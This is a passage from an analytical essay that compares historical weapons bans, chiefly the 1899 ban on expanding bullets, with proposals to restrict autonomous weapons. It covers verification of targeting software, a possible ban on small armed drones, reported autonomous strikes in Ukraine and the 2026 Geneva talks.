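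The ban on blinding lasers came almost a century after the bullet ban and closely resembles it. A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects, prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Scharre and Lamberth find the reasoning as strange as that behind the bullet ban, since blinding an enemy would have military value and surely causes less suffering than killing him. But the ban is narrow, and armies may still use "dazzlers", lasers that achieve much of the same effect by blinding a person temporarily.

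The table compares the five cases against the criteria. Its entries follow Scharre and Lamberth, except those marked with an asterisk, which are inferred from the weapon's history.

| Criterion | Expanding bullets | Gas | City bombing | Submarines against merchant ships | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | High* | Loophole in 1899; high by 1939 | Low | Low | High |
| Ability to comply | High* | High | Low | Low | High* |
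| Perceived horribleness | High in 1899, lower now* | High | High | High* | High |
| Military value | Small gain over jacketed bullets* | Unknown in 1915; modest by 1939 | Overestimated | High | Some, but dazzlers are lawful |
| Reciprocity | No evidence | Strong in 1939–45 | Strong until August 1940 | Fed escalation* | Untested* |
| Verification | No formal system; captured ammunition* | Use easy to see | Damage visible, intent unclear* | Sinkings visible* | No formal system |
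| States needed | Many* | Many* | Many* | Many* | Many* |
| Outcome | Largely held | Failed, then largely held | Failed | Failed | Held |

### A ban that cost armies little

A simpler explanation for the bullet ban's survival is that armies gave up almost nothing by accepting it. The best evidence is the contrast between 1874 and 1899. Delegates could build on the St Petersburg Declaration both times, but the ban passed only in 1899, after armies had switched to jacketed bullets for other reasons. By then only Britain had a large stake in expanding bullets, and it resisted longest among the states that eventually joined.

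The reasoning behind the 1868 ban also fits this explanation. Trobec describes the exploding rifle bullet as a "single enemy" munition. An artillery shell has to explode to hit several people, but a rifle bullet normally disables one man whether it explodes or not, so the delegates thought the explosive unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to expanding bullets if an ordinary bullet reliably disables the man it hits.

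Jacketed bullets could also cause large wounds, as the tumbling German bullet of 1914 showed, so an army could obey the Declaration and still inflict them. Coupland and Loye say that firearms and ammunition developed considerably over the twentieth century, and that doctors came to understand better what causes large wounds. Obeying the Declaration may have become even less of a military disadvantage after 1899.

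Other weapons made the choice of rifle bullet matter less. Artillery caused more casualties than rifles in the First World War. Machine guns generally fired the same cartridges as rifles, so the ban applied to them too, but their value came from the volume of fire, not the size of each wound. Expanding bullets therefore seem unlikely to have decided a battle on the Western Front. Testing this inference properly would require casualty figures by weapon and trials comparing how quickly expanding and ordinary bullets put soldiers out of action. The case study by Scharre and Lamberth contains neither.

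British military advice is the main evidence against this explanation. The advisers who feared facing an enemy with better stopping power thought the bullets had some value, even in a European war. But the Declaration did not apply to most colonial campaigns, so the British could still legally use the bullets where they thought they needed them most.

Like the expanding-bullet ban, the ban on blinding lasers leaves armies a lawful weapon that does nearly the same job. Crootof lists the availability of other means separately, while Scharre and Lamberth fold it into military value. These cases are a reason to keep it separate. Expanding bullets and blinding lasers both have military value, but much less when armies already have jacketed bullets and dazzlers. By contrast, gas in 1915 seemed to offer a way through the trenches that nothing else could, and in 1917 Germany had no means of cutting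 off Britain's supplies besides unrestricted submarine warfare.

Armies gave up little by obeying the bullet ban, but that cannot be the whole explanation for why it held. By Scharre and Lamberth's account, bombing civilians also achieved little, and both sides had wanted to avoid it. They should have lost little by holding back, yet their restraint collapsed within a year. Even when a weapon is of little use, armies need a rule they can follow without constant judgement and cannot easily break by mistake. The bullet ban was such a rule and also required little sacrifice, and the five cases are too few to show which mattered more.

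### What states knew when they signed

The three bans of 1899 also differed in how much anyone knew about the weapons. Britain had already used expanding bullets in war, so armies could judge what they would lose by giving them up. Gas shells did not yet exist, and Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American delegate, objected that nobody could show them to be inhumane or needlessly cruel. Aeroplanes had not yet flown. Governments that signed the declarations on gas and aerial bombardment were guessing at what they would lose, and they were likely to reconsider once the weapons existed.

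Positions on the 1899 balloon ban shifted within eight years as aviation developed. Britain had refused to ratify the ban, but by 1907 it had begun to fear that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy, and it supported an extension. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and turned against the ban. No invention changed the value of expanding bullets in this way. Armies already knew what the bullets could do, and rifles remained lethal without them.

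Some early bans have held, though. States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle. When Sweden and Switzerland proposed the ban in 1986, they had the same difficulty as the opponents of gas in 1899, because many governments regarded the weapon as science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross responded in 1994 with a pamphlet that compared laser injuries to the blindness gas had caused in the First World War. In early 1995 two laser weapons capable of blinding people came on the market, and the danger began to look real. The Pentagon cancelled its own research programme and backed a ban that year.

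How successful the 1899 bans look also depends on when one judges them. In 1918 the gas declaration looked like a complete failure. But states went on to ban the use of chemical weapons in war in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and their possession in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. By 2022, according to Scharre and Lamberth, states had destroyed 99 per cent of declared stockpiles. Some governments have still used gas, most recently Syria's, but the law on gas now covers more than the law on expanding bullets, which bans only their use.

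## What the bullet ban does and does not show about autonomous weapons

Hunters and police forces went on using expanding bullets after 1899, and the ban on using them in war largely held anyway. This is the most encouraging part of the history for anyone hoping to restrict a military use of AI. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the arms control treaties of that era did not restrict the underlying science and industry. States tried to restrict aircraft and submarines without restricting the internal combustion engine, and poison gas without restricting chemistry. Several of these attempts failed because of how the weapons worked in war, not because states could not define a submarine or because civilians kept their engines.

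Lamberth and Scharre model a narrow AI ban on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, not the 1899 Declaration. They suggest that states could single out especially troubling uses of AI, much as they restricted bullets that explode inside the body but not exploding projectiles in general. Lawyers now read the 1868 rule this way because armies came to disregard its original weight limit. The surviving rule depends on what a bullet is for. A similar rule for AI would also depend on purpose, which is hard to tell from a weapon's appearance.

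### Why "no AI" would not work like "no gas"

AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian and military uses. Lamberth and Scharre liken it to electricity, and they compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Such a ban would also lack a focal point, because people disagree about what counts as AI. States would argue over whether it covered their navigation systems, for example, a problem that a rule like "no gas" largely avoids.

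Expanding bullets and AI are both available to civilians, which makes it easy for a violator to get hold of a banned weapon. AI is also general-purpose, which makes it hard to define the banned weapon in the first place. A government can leave hollow-points to its police and issue jacketed cartridges to its soldiers, because a cartridge is a distinct object with one job. But the same image-recognition software might help a drone avoid trees, film a road or pick out a person to attack, so an army that has it for the first two uses already has much of what it needs for the third.

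Autonomous weapons are a narrower category than military AI, so a ban on them would be easier to state, but the category's boundaries are still unclear. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armies are automating the steps of an attack one at a time, much as carmakers moved from cruise control to automatic braking and self-parking. Since at least the 1980s, some countries have had air defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous.

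A rule about degrees of autonomy would be harder to apply than a rule about cartridges. But states could still ban one end of the scale, such as machines that choose human targets, and allow missile defences. Some prominent advocates now ask for something like this. In August, the UN and the Red Cross made a joint appeal that did not call for a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

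### What armies would give up

By 1899 armies could judge how useful expanding bullets would be, and most had little need for them. The value of autonomous weapons is less certain and probably much larger. In the 80,000 Hours interview from October 2025, Scharre said that 10,000 drones at the front need about 10,000 people to fly them. One person could launch a hundred autonomous drones, and the software costs almost nothing to copy. Drones that coordinated with one another could also attack from several directions at once and react faster than people can. He expected "strong competitive pressures to take humans out of the loop", at least in some situations, and called battlefield results the "ultimate arbiter".

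Scharre also gave reasons for doubt. AI systems tend to fail badly in conditions their designers did not anticipate, and an enemy will try to create such conditions. He thought highly automated war might be decades away, mainly because armies are slow to work out how to use new equipment. But states may refuse to give up a weapon even if it is not decisive. Lamberth and Scharre warn that calling AI "game-changing" could hinder restraint, even when the claim is exaggerated. In this respect autonomous weapons are more like gas in early 1915 than like expanding bullets in 1899.

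Jacketed bullets made the 1899 ban easy to obey, and remotely controlled drones might do the same for a ban on autonomous weapons. Most of the drones in Ukraine had human pilots when Scharre gave the interview, so an army without autonomous drones could still fight with piloted ones. But piloted drones are a less complete substitute than jacketed bullets were. Jacketed bullets gave an infantryman no comparable handicap, whereas a piloted drone needs a trained operator and usually a communications link, which the enemy can try to jam.

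The moral objection to autonomous weapons is also different. Opponents of the dum-dum bullet could point to the wound, but a drone that chooses its own target makes the same wound as one with a pilot, so claims about superfluous injury do little to support a ban. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, objects instead to a machine making the decision. UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* quotes his warning that the world is close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Scharre worries about civilian deaths, and about a "flash war" in which machines escalate a conflict faster than leaders can stop it. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices swing too violently, but he sees no good way to pause a war.

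Scharre also calls the humanitarian case for autonomy "super strong". Guided bombs have reduced civilian deaths compared with Second World War bombing, and AI might continue the trend if the armies using it want to spare civilians. British doctors made a similar argument for the dum-dum bullet, which was less likely to pass through one man and hit another. Their argument did not prevent the ban, but the possible humanitarian gain from more precise weapons is much greater.

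### Inspecting a bullet and inspecting software

A soldier who picks up an enemy cartridge can usually see whether it holds an expanding bullet. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one because its algorithm, unlike its sensors, is not visible. Inspectors could ask to examine the software, but they might learn the weapon's weaknesses, so its owner has a reason to refuse. The owner could also install different software after the inspectors left, which is far quicker than building another missile.

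Lamberth and Scharre consider two remedies. Devices fitted to the weapons could alert inspectors to any change in the software, or manufacturers could build approved code into hardware that nobody can rewrite. The first would require better technology and a lot of trust. It could also backfire, because a routine update just before a conflict might look like cheating. They conclude that inspections will remain a weak option until states can deal with rapid updates.

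They see more promise in controlling the specialised chips used to train the largest AI models, because the chips are physical objects and few countries control their supply. This would do little about drones, because running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, and trained models spread quickly once someone publishes or steals them.

The 1899 Declaration had no inspectors either, and its parties relied on what they found on the battlefield. Wreckage from autonomous weapons can sometimes provide similar evidence. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Rosenquist (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation*, relays a *New York Times* report that Ukrainian investigators and outside experts found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercially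 available computer, in the wreckage. They concluded that people had sent the drone towards the area but that its onboard AI had picked the object to hit.

Some violations of a ban might therefore be detected. But the computer alone would prove little, since the same part could guide a drone to a target that a person had chosen. An accused government could say that a person had chosen the target, and its accusers would need to recover the software or the drone's records to refute the claim.

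### A worked example: small armed drones

Lamberth and Scharre propose a way round the problem of hidden software. If states fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they run, because a rule allowing only "dumb" ones would be very hard to check. Some Cold War treaties set a precedent by limiting or banning whole classes of missile because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads.

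Such a ban could be fairly clear if it covered, for example, any armed drone below a certain weight, since anyone could check by weighing a captured drone. The term "anti-personnel" would be harder to apply, because a small drone that attacks a truck can usually attack the driver too. States would have to prohibit both uses or go back to judging each drone by its purpose. The weight limit would also be arbitrary, like the 400-gram limit of 1868, and manufacturers could build drones just above it.

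Governments could comply by not buying or issuing autonomous weapons, as they do with expanding bullets. Soldiers could still fix explosives to a civilian drone, much as British troops in Sudan cut the tips off their bullets, but they would gain far more from it than those troops did. Use in battle would be easy to verify because drones leave wreckage and often video, while stockpiles would be hard to check because an unarmed drone in a warehouse is legal and quick to convert.

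Military value is the biggest obstacle to a ban on small armed drones. Because nobody can reliably tell which drones are autonomous, the ban would also have to cover the piloted ones that both sides in Ukraine use in huge numbers. The moral case for banning piloted drones is weaker, because a person chooses each target. Reciprocity could help sustain a ban in peacetime, since every army would benefit if its enemies had no small armed drones, but it would do little to start one during a war, when neither side wants to stop first. Cheap drones also favour small states and armed groups, so a great many parties would have to cooperate.

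Scharre had earlier helped to propose a narrower measure. In 2019 he, Ronald Arkin, Stuart Russell, Toby Walsh and other researchers, who disagreed about a ban, wrote a policy roadmap for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* recommending a time-limited moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people. Armies could have kept their piloted drones, which makes the moratorium much easier to accept than a ban on all small armed drones. But checking compliance would have meant finding out what the software does. With expanding bullets, states never had to choose between a rule that was easier to accept and one that was easier to check, because people could see the feature they objected to.

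### Which precedent fits

Campaigners cite the ban on blinding lasers more often than the bullet ban. The ICRC (2026) argues that the laser ban worked because states acted before the weapon spread, and that the same "can and must be done" for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch made a similar case in 2015. Lamberth and Scharre partly agree, since armies find it easier to give up a weapon they do not yet rely on. But the laser ban covered one narrow device and left armies a lawful way to dazzle an enemy. Designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and some armies already depend on it for missile defence.

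The bullet ban is a poor example of acting early, because Britain had already used dum-dum bullets in its colonial wars. It does show that a ban can succeed after a weapon's first use, which is useful to campaigners now that autonomous weapons have probably been used. But most armies in 1899 had not adopted expanding bullets and had no plans that depended on them.

Crootof's work supports a more pessimistic view. As Scharre and Lamberth summarise it, states resist banning a weapon that offers the "only means of accomplishing certain goals". This is a serious objection to a ban on every autonomous weapon, because a ship's crew may have no time to make decisions when under attack by several missiles. The objection is weaker against a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since piloted drones, artillery and infantry can achieve many of the same goals. How much weaker depends on how well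 piloted drones withstand jamming.

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer think that campaigners have copied earlier bans too closely. In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), they compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers, land mines and cluster munitions, each of which is a recognisable type of weapon. They would rather states required human control over the use of force, which avoids having to define a prohibited object. Their proposal suits the technology better than a copy of the 1899 Declaration would. Its weakness is that "human control" is also a matter of degree. An officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds has some control, and rules that left this much room for judgement did badly in both world wars.

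### Drones in Ukraine and the talks in Geneva

Fully autonomous drones may have killed people for the first time in about 2024. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten drones killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. Manufacturers have an interest in making such claims, and in August 2026 UN Geneva still described reports of fully autonomous drones in battle as unconfirmed. The evidence for the Zaporizhzhia attack is better because investigators examined the wreckage.

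Both attacks suggest that armies see enough military value in autonomy to try it in combat. They also make restraint through reciprocity harder, since each side can now point to the other's use. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists say autonomous drones have appeared in select instances without a widespread rollout. If they are right, the ICRC's argument for acting early still has some force.

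According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Scharre thinks military incentives make a total ban unrealistic but supports more specific measures. In the interview, Scharre called for countries to agree on some common rules, though he said AI-designed biological weapons worried him more than autonomous weapons did. In August 2026 he appeared on CNN to discuss the dangers of handing targeting to machines and how governments might prevent the worst outcomes, according to CNAS's *UN, Red Cross Call for Rules on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

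Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the laser ban. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed negotiations on new rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and only about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Halfway through the conference, the group counted 98 supporters, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

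The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened over the final days. A plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 became a plan to negotiate an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" and to "negotiate". By half past three on Saturday morning, the mention of prohibitions had been removed and states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of two more years of delay.

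Of Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, the outcome bears mainly on the number of states needed. Wide support achieves little if the few objecting states are the ones building the weapons. Scharre raised this problem in the Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons* when he asked whether there is "any room for agreement" between the United States, Russia and China. The outcome also does not improve clarity, another of the criteria, because the delegates did not settle what a future agreement would prohibit.

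The voting rule also matters, because under a consensus rule either Britain or the United States could have stopped the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. The majority outvoted them, and Britain later joined. Løvold argues that states serious about regulating AI weapons must now pursue rules outside the convention, where a majority could again go ahead without the objectors. The United States never joined the bullet ban, but the ban survived because an army gained so little by using the bullets. Under a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia or the United States, members would give up weapons that may prove far more useful, while possible enemies kept them.
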